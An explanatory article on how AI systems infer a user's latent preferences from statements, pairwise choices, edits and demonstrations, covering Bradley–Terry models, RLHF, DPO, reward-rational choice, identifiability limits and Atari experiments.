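# Learning one preference from what people say, choose, edit and demonstrate

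## In what ways can a person show an AI system the same preference?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what a person wants from what they say and do. AI writing assistants depend on it because two people who make the same request may want quite different emails. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text.

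A user who wants short emails can tell the assistant so, pick the shorter of two drafts, delete a paragraph from a draft before sending it, or write an email herself at the length she likes. These acts (a statement, a choice, an edit and a demonstration) are feedback channels, ways for the system to learn her preference. The system observes only the acts, so researchers call the preference itself *latent*.

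### What each act records, costs and leaves open

A user can state the preference directly, for example by typing "keep my emails short". The system records the sentence and can use it at once by adding it to the prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives before it writes. Typing the sentence takes a few seconds, but knowing what to type can be harder. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that users may not list all their preferences in a prompt, or even be aware of them. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, found some evidence of this in a study of 16 people, many of them doctoral students with experience of prompting. The participants wrote their own prompts for email tasks and also supplied four example emails each. In blind head-to-head comparisons, they preferred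 the emails from their own prompts 46.9% of the time. The same model, GPT-4, did slightly better (51.6%) when its prompt held their example emails instead. The gap and the sample are both small, but the participants had practice at saying what they wanted.

A statement is also vague. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) note that people understand a word like "slow" differently when they tell a robot how to move. Similarly, "short" could mean 60 words or 150, and the user has not said whether it covers emails to her boss.

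A choice records the request, the two drafts and which one she picked. She has to read both drafts, which adds up to a lot of work over many choices. Shankar and colleagues asked 10 adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Getting the same information from pairwise choices required 153 comparisons, and participants had completed about 41 when they reached the 30-minute limit. That scheme was deliberately exhaustive. A single choice between two emails takes little effort, but it also gives the system very little information.

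One problem is that a choice only compares the options offered. If a user picks 250 words over 300, the system can't tell that she wanted 60. One member of the team behind the email study labelled 500 pairs of drafts, and a model that learned from those choices still did worse than one that learned from four of the same person's example emails. The data come from one person, who also helped design the winning method, but Shaikh and colleagues give a more general explanation: the model had written both drafts in each pair, so neither resembled what the person would have written.

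A choice doesn't reveal the reason for it, either. The shorter draft may also have been the friendlier one, or the one without a stock opening line. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system can easily credit the wrong feature because each comparison carries so little information. *From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a remedy. After each choice, the person sees the conclusions the model would draw from it, in plain sentences, and can affirm or edit them.

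An edit gives the system more information. Misra and colleagues record the context (the request, plus material such as the existing document or the user's calendar), the assistant's draft, and the text she ended up with. If she changes nothing, they call it an empty edit. Deleting the paragraph takes effort, but she would do it anyway because she needs an email she can send. The usual measure of how much she changed is the edit cost, most often the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Edits can be large. In the email study, the average distance between GPT-4's draft and the participant's final version was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no change.

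An edit still doesn't show why the person made it. They may have deleted a paragraph because it was too long, wrong, off-topic or unsuited to this recipient. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that edits can therefore be interpreted in several ways. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that drafts outreach emails and learns from an edit only if the LLM first judges that it concerns format and style. This works well enough when someone changes "Best regards" to "Thanks", but a deleted paragraph is harder to classify, because cutting for length and cutting for content can leave the same text.

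Writing the email from scratch usually takes the most effort. The system records the request and the finished email, with no draft beside it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use this to distinguish a demonstration, which does not depend on the system's behaviour, from a correction, which starts from something imperfect that the system did. In practice the distinction is loose. Shaikh and colleagues let participants produce their "demonstrations" by editing a GPT-4 draft, and the same email then counts as a correction if the system keeps the draft and as a demonstration if it does not.

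A demonstration shows directly what a good email looks like, but not which of its properties matter. The user's email is short, but it also has no greeting and ends with her initials, and she may not care about either of those. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations are generally consistent with more than one underlying preference, that they require a person who can do the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. Someone who writes briefly because she types slowly might be happy with longer drafts from an assistant.

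### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is *explicit* when the person states what they want. It is *implicit* when the system must infer the preference from what the person does, such as picking a draft, editing it or leaving it unchanged.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or posts, draws the line differently and counts deliberate ratings as explicit even though they involve no words. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives star ratings and "likes" as examples of explicit feedback, and clicks, views and purchases as examples of implicit feedback. Implicit signals are plentiful in these systems but hard to interpret. A click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never clicked on an item may never have seen it.

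Researchers who work on training from feedback also disagree among themselves about which feedback is explicit. Kaufmann and colleagues call feedback explicit if the person intends it as feedback, and implicit if it is a side effect of doing something else. They count natural language as explicit. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, count it as implicit, because a program has to interpret a sentence before learning from it but doesn't have to interpret a button press. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats rankings and numerical scores as explicit and the user's follow-up messages, such as "too long", as implicit. These disagreements are only about labels, but a reader told that implicit feedback is noisy needs to know whether that means clicks or sentences.

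The fields agree more on the scarcity of explicit feedback. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, review earlier work on recommender systems which found that explicit feedback takes extra effort, that only a small share of users provide it, and that more expressive users are over-represented as a result. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, note the same scarcity in LLM chats and look for signals that require no extra effort from the user. They recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid online workers who were reading LLM answers. When a model that predicts which answers people prefer used these signals, its accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, which still left more than a third of its predictions wrong.

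### How feedback becomes training

A stated preference can go straight into the prompt, but learning from choices, edits or demonstrations usually requires some training. A few methods are common for this.

A **reward function** is a rule that gives each possible output a number, higher for outputs the person prefers. We write it as $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the request and $y$ is the email. For the user who wants short emails, a crude reward function would be minus the number of words. That function would rank an empty email highest, so her actual reward function must also weigh content, and no one, including her, can write it down.

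A **reward model** is a network that estimates the reward function from feedback. It takes a request and a draft and returns a number. To train it on people's choices, researchers need a way to relate them to the rewards, which can't be observed directly.

The **Bradley–Terry model** supplies that link. It says that the chance of preferring draft A to draft B depends on the difference of their rewards:

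$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is a logistic curve, written $\sigma$, applied to $\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person acts on their reward function. If the short draft has reward 2, the long one has reward 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the user picks the short draft about 73% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ she picks it more than 99% of the time, and at $\beta = 0$ she picks at random. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities, so choices can only reveal how much better one draft is than another.

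Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed picks as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the draft she picked, $y_l$ is the one she passed over, and $\beta$ is set to 1. Data from other channels can also be written as comparisons. In simulated game-like control tasks, Metz and colleagues treated each correction as preferred to the behaviour it corrected, and each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour. A second stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts the LLM so that its drafts score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the LLM's original behaviour. The two stages together are the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

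**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the LLM to reproduce example outputs by raising the probability of each example given its request. It doesn't use rewards. An example can be an email the user wrote herself or a draft she has edited. When it is an edited draft, SFT doesn't use the original version.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** does use it. DPO trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred, like a reward model, but it adjusts the LLM directly. This is possible because the second stage of RLHF has a known solution: the ideal LLM $\pi$ gives each output its original probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$ and then rescaled, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Turned round, this says that the reward of an output is $s(y) = \alpha\,[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$, a measure of how much likelier the output has become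 since training began, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

In words, DPO raises the probability of the shortened email relative to the long draft, and measures both against where the LLM began. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $\alpha$. It is a different quantity from the rationality parameter.)

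### The two assumptions behind combining them

Combining a statement, a choice, an edit and a demonstration into one estimate requires assuming that they all arise from a single latent preference and that the system knows how each one does. The Bradley–Terry model describes how choices arise from a preference. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) outlines a broader account, reward-rational choice, which treats every kind of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options.

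Gao and colleagues conjecture that a hidden preference drives a user's edits and that a short description in words can capture it. They allow the preference to differ by context, since the same person may write informally to family and formally to a colleague. They also acknowledge that preferences can change over time and that a user's edits may contradict them. Their experiments could not test the conjecture, because GPT-4 played the user and followed a preference that the researchers had written in advance. A human may not have such a definite preference. In their 2024 taxonomy, Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist where the judgement is subjective and possibly inconsistent, as in matters of taste.

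A reward function also puts preferences in a single order. If the user prefers draft A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can match those preferences. Shankar and colleagues say that human preferences are often like this. They give the example of someone who likes fast robots and silent robots but dislikes a fast, silent one that might startle them. This example shows two features interacting rather than a cycle, and a reward function can handle it by scoring the combination.

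The assumption about how acts arise is more technical and easier to overlook. For edits, Misra and colleagues assume that if the ideal LLM for a user is k times as likely to produce a short draft as a long one, the user is k times as likely to turn the long draft into the short one as the reverse. Under this assumption, pairs of drafts and edited texts follow the Bradley–Terry model, which allows their guarantees for learning from such pairs to hold. But a user who fixes a wrong date and leaves three wordy paragraphs alone isn't editing for length in the way the assumption requires.

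People also act with the system in mind. Li and colleagues, who interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms, describe a user who skips videos she normally enjoys, hoping the platform will show her something different. A system that treats a skip as dislike would wrongly infer that she dislikes those videos. Giving no feedback is also ambiguous. Metz and colleagues note that a system can interpret it as silent agreement, which is a guess about why the person stayed silent.

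The two assumptions are hard to check separately. Suppose a user says she wants short emails and then sends a long draft without editing it. She may have no single preference about length, and like brevity in general but not in this email. Or she may have one, and have sent the draft unedited because she was in a hurry. In both cases the system has only her statement, the draft and the fact that she didn't edit it, so it can't tell which explanation is right.

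## How can one model interpret a choice, an edit and a demonstration?

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one rule for turning a picked draft, a deleted paragraph and a finished email into evidence about the same reward function. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of things she could have done, and they assume that she tends to choose options that lead to behaviour she likes. They call the choice "implicit" because people often see no list of options, for example when they delete a paragraph.

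Jeon and colleagues work on robots, so their examples involve mechanical arms and floor plans, but the rule requires only a reward function over the things a system might do. For a writing assistant, those are the emails it might write.

### From an act to a probability

The **choice set** $C$ contains the options the person was choosing among. When she picks between two drafts, $C$ is the two drafts she was shown. When she edits a draft, the system has to assume a choice set, which might include leaving the draft alone, cutting this paragraph, cutting a different one, or adding a sentence.

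The **grounding function**, written $\psi$, maps each option to behaviour. It is needed because a reward function scores emails, and many things people do are not emails. For an instruction to keep off the water, for example, Jeon and colleagues score the behaviour that the instruction would lead to. Where an option leaves several behaviours open, $\psi$ gives a probability distribution over them.

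The third part is a formula for how likely the person is to pick option $c^*$ if her reward function is $r$:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a behaviour and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the behaviours an option might lead to. The numerator grows with the reward of what she picked. The denominator adds up the same quantity for everything she could have picked, so a given choice is less probable when she had good alternatives. $\beta$ is the rationality parameter from the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers call a person who follows this formula *Boltzmann-rational*.

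The system wants to reason in the other direction, from the act to the reward function, and Bayes' rule does that:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

The model starts with a probability $P(r)$ for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed act under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This takes too much computation with a realistic number of candidates, so researchers approximate it or look for the single reward function that makes the observed acts most probable. Training a reward model on pairs of drafts is an example of the second approach.

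Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's average reward falls short of the best available by $\varepsilon$, and we know nothing else about how she chooses. The model that requires the fewest further assumptions is the highest-entropy, or most spread-out, distribution with that average. Maximising $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ while holding the average reward and the total probability fixed gives $\log p_c = \beta r_c + \text{constant}$, which is the formula above. A smaller shortfall means a larger $\beta$. With two drafts with rewards of 1 and 0, a $\beta$ of 2 corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.12.

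The derivation explains why the formula is a sensible default when a person's errors are unknown, but it doesn't show that people err in this way. For example, a user who always clicks the draft on the left makes a different sort of error. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that the default can make inference much worse when the person's errors follow another pattern.

### Working out each case

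For a comparison, $C$ contains the two drafts, and each draft is its own grounding. The sum in the denominator then has two terms, so the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

A demonstration has the same trivial grounding, since the email she wrote is one that the system could have written. What changes is the choice set, which now contains every email she could have written:

$$P(y \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

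Nobody can list all those emails, so the sum needs approximating. The number of possible emails also explains why a demonstration can carry so much information. If $\beta$ is very large, choosing draft A over draft B shows that A is at least as good as B, while writing an email shows that it is at least as good as every email she could have written instead.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. Its reward function has three unknown weights, for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. A comparison between two paths, one of them over the rug, ruled out the reward functions that favour walking on the rug. It gave no information about the goal, because both paths ended there. A demonstration also ruled out the reward functions that penalise reaching the goal or favour a dirty rug, because the alternatives included paths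 that stopped short of the goal and paths that grazed the rug.

The grounding for corrections is less obvious. When someone pushes a robot arm, the choice set is all the pushes she could have given. Each push $\Delta q$ corresponds to the robot's planned path, $\xi_R$, shifted by that push, with $A^{-1}$ spreading the shift smoothly along the rest of the path: $\psi(\Delta q) = \xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q$. For a text edit, the simplest equivalent is the draft with the edit applied. In the rug example, a correction was about as informative as a demonstration, except that it revealed nothing about the goal, because every possible correction still ended at the goal. Likewise, if every edit she might plausibly make to an email leaves it polite, her edits can't show whether she cares about politeness.

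Jeon and colleagues describe a simpler reading of a correction, which they call an improvement. It treats the correction as a comparison between just two options, the original and the corrected version. Metz and colleagues used this reading, and so does DPO when it trains on edits. However, it ignores all the other edits she could have made.

For a verbal instruction, the choice set is the instructions that the system can interpret. Jeon and colleagues map each one to a uniform distribution over the behaviours consistent with it. "Under 100 words" would then represent all emails of fewer than 100 words, each equally likely, and the instruction's reward would be the average reward of those emails. The system therefore also learns from what she didn't say. If she wanted 30-word emails, "under 50 words" would have had a higher average reward, so "under 100 words" is evidence that she doesn't.

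The uniform distribution is the weak point. Most strings of fewer than 100 words are gibberish, so an email assistant would have to average over sensible replies only. In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) says that an instruction such as "prefer to avoid water" calls for weighting some behaviours above others. The general formula allows any distribution, so both problems can be fixed. But "short" is vague, so whoever defines the grounding function still has to decide which emails count as short and how strongly to prefer them.

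Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between two options, pressing the off button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path it was about to take. The probability of pressing is therefore a logistic curve in the difference between the rewards of those two paths. Rohin Shah explains in a 2020 issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* that if the system had the right reward function, the person would probably let it carry on, so an attempt to switch it off is evidence that its estimate of the reward is wrong. A user who presses "stop" halfway through a draft gives a writing assistant the same kind of evidence.

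Some of the other cases have less obvious interpretations. Experiments have found that people reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. So Jeon and colleagues ground a punishment in the behaviour the person had expected, which the system may never have observed. They also treat the state of a room when the robot arrives as evidence of what people want. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have deliberately avoided walking on the carpet. For an email assistant, the equivalent might be a sent-mail folder full of three-line messages.

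### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the system considers only two possibilities. If the user wants short emails, a short draft is worth 1 to her and a long one 0. If she doesn't care about length, both are worth 0. The system initially assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2, and $\beta$ is 2.

She picks the short draft from a pair. If she wants short emails, the probability of that pick is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.881$. If she is indifferent, it is 0.5. The system's belief that she wants short emails becomes

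$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.64$$

That is a modest rise, but a single pick could not have raised the belief above 0.67. Even a perfectly reliable user picks the short draft with a probability of at most 1, which is only twice the 0.5 for an indifferent user.

Next, the assistant gives her a long draft, which she can leave alone, cut or add to. If she wants short emails, leaving it alone is worth 0, cutting it is worth 1 and adding to it is worth −1. If she is indifferent, all three are worth 0. Either kind of edit also takes effort, which lowers its value by 0.5. The table gives the probability of each act and the system's belief after seeing it, starting from 0.64.

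| What she does | Net value if she wants short | Probability | Net value if indifferent | Probability | Belief that she wants short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 0.5 | 0.72 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Leaves it | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Adds | −1.5 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

When she cuts a paragraph, the probability that she wants short emails rises to about 0.86, because someone who wants short emails is about 3.4 times as likely to make that cut as someone who doesn't. Leaving the draft alone would have been weaker evidence, at about 2 to 1, that she doesn't want short emails. People who want short emails often leave a long draft alone too, because editing is a nuisance.

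The effort term is an addition to the basic formula. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the framework ignored how much effort feedback takes, and Jeon and colleagues note that their model could be extended to include it. The term makes an act stronger evidence when it took effort, and a failure to act weaker evidence. Without it, the cut would have raised the belief only to 0.82, and leaving the draft alone would have lowered it further, to 0.38.

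The belief also depends on the choice set. If the system used the "improvement" reading but compared only the long draft with the shortened one, the belief would reach 0.83 instead of 0.86, because the comparison would ignore that she could have made the email longer and didn't.

Finally, she writes an email herself, and it is short. Suppose she could have written a short, medium or long email, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to her if she wants short ones. She would then write the short one with probability 0.67, compared with 0.33 if she is indifferent, so the belief that she wants short emails rises from 0.86 to 0.92. But longer emails also take longer to type, which matters for the slow typist from the previous section. If the extra typing lowers the value of a medium email by 0.5 and a long one by 1, an indifferent user would also write the short one with probability 0.67, to save effort. Someone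 who wants short emails would do so with probability 0.87, and the belief rises only to 0.89.

Both the list of hypotheses and the multiplication are open to some doubt. The system could have included a third hypothesis, that she doesn't care about length but found the paragraph she cut off-topic. Such a user would pick between the two drafts at random and be as likely to cut the paragraph as someone who wants short emails. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that she wants short emails is 0.47 after the pick and only 0.58 after the cut. The example reached 0.86 partly because it left out the possibility that the paragraph was off-topic.

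Combining the acts meant multiplying their likelihood ratios, 1.76 for the pick and 3.40 for the cut, to get about 6 to 1. Jeon and colleagues write the general version as a product over all the person's acts, which is valid only if the acts are independent once the reward function is fixed. Whatever makes her deviate from her preference in one act must be unrelated to whatever makes her deviate in the next. That fails if she was hurrying all afternoon to catch a train. In the extreme case, where one cause settled both acts, the cut adds nothing to what the pick had already shown, and the belief should stay at 0.64. The system can't tell from the two acts alone whether they shared a cause.

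### The kind of feedback is also a choice

Jeon and colleagues point out that the independence assumption can also fail when a person can choose whether to edit, type an instruction or press "stop", because that choice may itself be informative. The assumption is reasonable when the system asks for one kind of feedback at a time, such as demonstrations during training and comparisons later.

They call this a *meta-choice* and apply the same formula a second time. Each kind of feedback $i$ has its own choice set $C_i$, and the person picks among the kinds with probability

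$$P(C_i \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(C_i)}[r(\xi)]\big)$$

where $\psi_0(C_i)$ is the distribution of behaviours she would bring about if she used that kind. A separate parameter, $\beta_0$, measures how well she chooses among the kinds. The probability of a particular correction is then the probability that she chose to correct at all, times the probability that she chose that correction.

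One experiment tested this on a simulated robot that walks to a goal across a grid with lava on it. A simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was the best option. A system that considered only whether she switched it off or did nothing learned something from her choice. A system that also considered that she could have corrected the robot, and hadn't, became more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, correcting the path was best, and her choice not to switch the robot off showed how much reaching the goal mattered.

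Using the meta-choice reduced *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the estimated reward function instead of the true one, in tests of the robot in new layouts. The advantage grew with $\beta_0$ and vanished when the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random. The system did worse if it assumed a deliberate choice when there was none. That would be a concern for a writing assistant, because a user may edit a draft instead of typing "shorter, please" just because her cursor was already in the text.

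### What the other simulations tested

The paper also combines three kinds of feedback in a case study on a robot arm. The arm must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, and the researchers considered 1,371 candidate settings of those three weights. They began with a *proxy reward*, a hand-written reward function that works well in two training environments but can't be trusted elsewhere. Many candidates matched it in training but moved the arm too close to the person or the table in two test environments. An improved path ruled out some of these, and one comparison ruled out more. Every remaining candidate produced the best path in all four environments.

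In a further experiment, the system chose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison, each time requesting whichever was predicted to rule out the most candidates. The experiment used eight 25-by-25 grids, four for learning and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many candidates at first and then levelled off, while comparisons were slower but ended up more precise. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

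In these two studies, a single answer removes every candidate that disagrees with it, so they don't allow for mistakes by the person. The lava simulation does, but only for the kind of mistakes the formula describes. None of the studies involved human subjects. They show that the inference works if people behave as the model assumes. Jeon and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well people give each kind of feedback and choose among the kinds.

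### Almost any act fits if the choice set is free

Except in comparisons, the system rarely observes the choice set, meaning the options the person chose from. It has to assume one, and if the assumption is flexible enough, any act can count as reward-rational.

The user who asks for short emails and then sends a long draft unedited may find editing very tiresome. If the penalty for an edit in the worked example is 2 instead of 0.5, a user who wants short emails leaves the long draft alone 88% of the time. Or she may have been on her phone and never noticed that she could edit, in which case her choice set had only one option. The formula then gives her act a probability of 1 whatever her reward function is, so the system learns nothing from it.

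The rationality parameter has a similar problem. $\beta$ and $r$ enter the formula only as a product, so the probabilities stay the same if we double one and halve the other, or change the sign of both. A user who loves short emails and chooses well therefore behaves exactly like a user who hates them and reliably picks what she likes least. Only the researchers' assumption that $\beta$ is positive rules out the second description.

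Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process that turns her reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

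Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a system can't rule out such planners by preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour. Among the simplest explanations are that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless, and that she wants to do precisely what she does at each moment. An account with realistic human biases is more complicated, and reversing both its reward function and its planner gives an account with the opposite preferences that is about as complicated. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. They conclude that the system needs assumptions about human rationality that it can't get from observing behaviour.

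Reward-rational choice is a set of such assumptions, so the theorem doesn't refute it, but the theorem does mean that the assumptions need support from somewhere else. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how well the formula fits people in experiments, since everything depends on it, and whether any feedback wouldn't fit the framework. Another asked what the framework allows researchers to do that they couldn't do before.

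Jeon and colleagues don't claim that the framework covers every kind of feedback, and they describe a wrong choice set as a major concern. They argue mostly that the framework is useful, because it gives researchers a recipe for interpreting new kinds of feedback and led the team to the meta-choice. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers were persuaded that the meta-choice was new and useful, and that the framework helped in comparing existing methods. This argument seems a fair answer to the charge that the paper was only a literature review, but it doesn't really answer the worry that the framework can fit anything.

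It is better to fix the choice set, the grounding and the sign of $\beta$ before looking at the data, so that the data can reveal errors in the model. If no candidate reward function makes a person's acts at all likely, at least one assumption is wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, note that a system can also easily detect an act outside its assumed choice set, although this check misses a wrong set that happens to contain the act. Listing the right options isn't quite enough, because under the Boltzmann formula, adding several near-copies of one option sharply lowers the probability of the others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a different formula to avoid this.

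Fixing the choice set in advance is harder once the system is in use. Shah considers the recipe most suitable when people give feedback in a separate training phase, and thinks it is less clear how to apply it when the person and the system act at the same time. If an assistant has inferred that she likes short emails, it will offer her shorter drafts, and those drafts determine what she can pick or edit next.

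Economists have a parallel problem, because they can't observe which products a shopper considered before buying one. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) places general restrictions on how attention can work, without specifying it exactly, and draws only those conclusions about preferences that hold under many different attention rules. A rough version of the same test for the email example is to vary the assumed effort of an edit from 0 to 2. Across that range, a cut raises the belief that she wants short emails from 0.64 to between 0.82 and 0.92, so it is always evidence that she does. If she leaves the draft alone, the belief ends up between 0.38 and 0.62, so leaving it alone could be fairly good evidence against wanting short emails or almost no evidence at all, depending on how much effort the system guessed an edit takes.

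## Does learning from several kinds of feedback work better than learning from one?

In simulations, which provide most of the evidence, learning from several kinds of feedback often works better than learning from one. A second kind helps when it resolves uncertainty left by the first, but it can make results worse when it is misleading.

Suppose the user could send a short, medium or long email. There are six ways to rank the three. If she always writes the kind she likes best and she writes a short one, two rankings remain, because the system doesn't know whether she prefers medium to long. If she instead picks a medium draft over a long one, three rankings remain, because short could come anywhere. The two acts together leave only one ranking, with short first, medium second and long last.

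More comparisons could also have settled the ranking, so the example doesn't show that the system needs demonstrations. To see what a second kind of feedback adds in principle, we need to know what would remain uncertain no matter how much data we had from the first.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions a system can't tell apart even with unlimited data of one kind. They assume that the system knows exactly how the person produces the data, including her rationality parameter. Their results concern agents that act over many steps, but a single email is enough to show the main idea. Here are four invented reward functions for the user:

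| Reward function | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 13 | 12 | 10 |

If she always writes the best email, A, B, C and D all predict the same demonstrations. Comparisons without errors rule out C, which ranks long above medium, but they can't separate A, B and D, which rank the emails in the same order. If she makes errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the system can also tell A from B, because she picks short over medium 73% of the time under A and 88% under B. It still can't tell A from D, because D adds 10 to every email's score.

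A person who makes errors can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does, because the error rate shows how much better one option is than another. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing the person choose between each pair many times. That much repetition is unrealistic, since no user will choose between the same two emails hundreds of times.

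The difference between A and B matters when the assistant is unsure what its action will lead to. For example, it might have to choose between producing a medium email for certain and taking a gamble that is equally likely to produce a short or a long one. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average under both functions. The medium email is worth 2 under A, so the assistant should choose it, but only 1 under B, so the assistant should gamble. If the assistant can choose the email's length directly, the ambiguity is harmless, because all four functions rank the short email first. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion. Most of the feedback they study is enough to find the best behaviour in the environment that produced the data, but error-free comparisons may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance.

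Over many steps, demonstrations leave some extra ambiguity. One source of it is *potential shaping*, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. Here $\Phi$ gives each situation a number and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In effect, the person gets a bonus for entering a situation and gives it back on leaving, so the total depends only on where she started. Since she can't change where she started, her demonstrations stay the same. Comparisons between behaviours with different starting points can detect the change. For the email user, that would mean comparing a reply to her boss with a reply to a friend, which assistants don't normally ask about.

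Adding demonstrations to unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors would therefore reveal nothing new in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that each can rule out something the other can't. But they note that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest that data from several environments may help more. The practical case for combining sources thus depends mainly on how much can be learned from each in the limited time a person will give.

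### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) were mainly concerned with limited time. They trained programs to play nine video games without showing the programs the score. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game, and the program began by imitating them. It then played by itself while an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips. A reward model learned from the comparisons, the program trained on that model's rewards, and the annotator then compared clips of the new play.

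A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. Some runs also generated comparisons automatically from the demonstrations, by ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the program's early play. The annotator was usually another program, which chose the clip that earned more points.

The table gives average scores after 6,800 comparisons for the six games where Ibarz and colleagues list both figures. The runs with demonstrations include the automatic comparisons.

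| Game | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | The demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 641 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | −8 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 74,374 |

Demonstrations more than doubled the score in Q*bert. Demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons also produced a higher score there than 6,800 comparisons alone. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the demonstrator played worse than the program could learn to play on its own. Ibarz and colleagues consider the differences in most of the other games insignificant, and Breakout scores varied a lot between runs.

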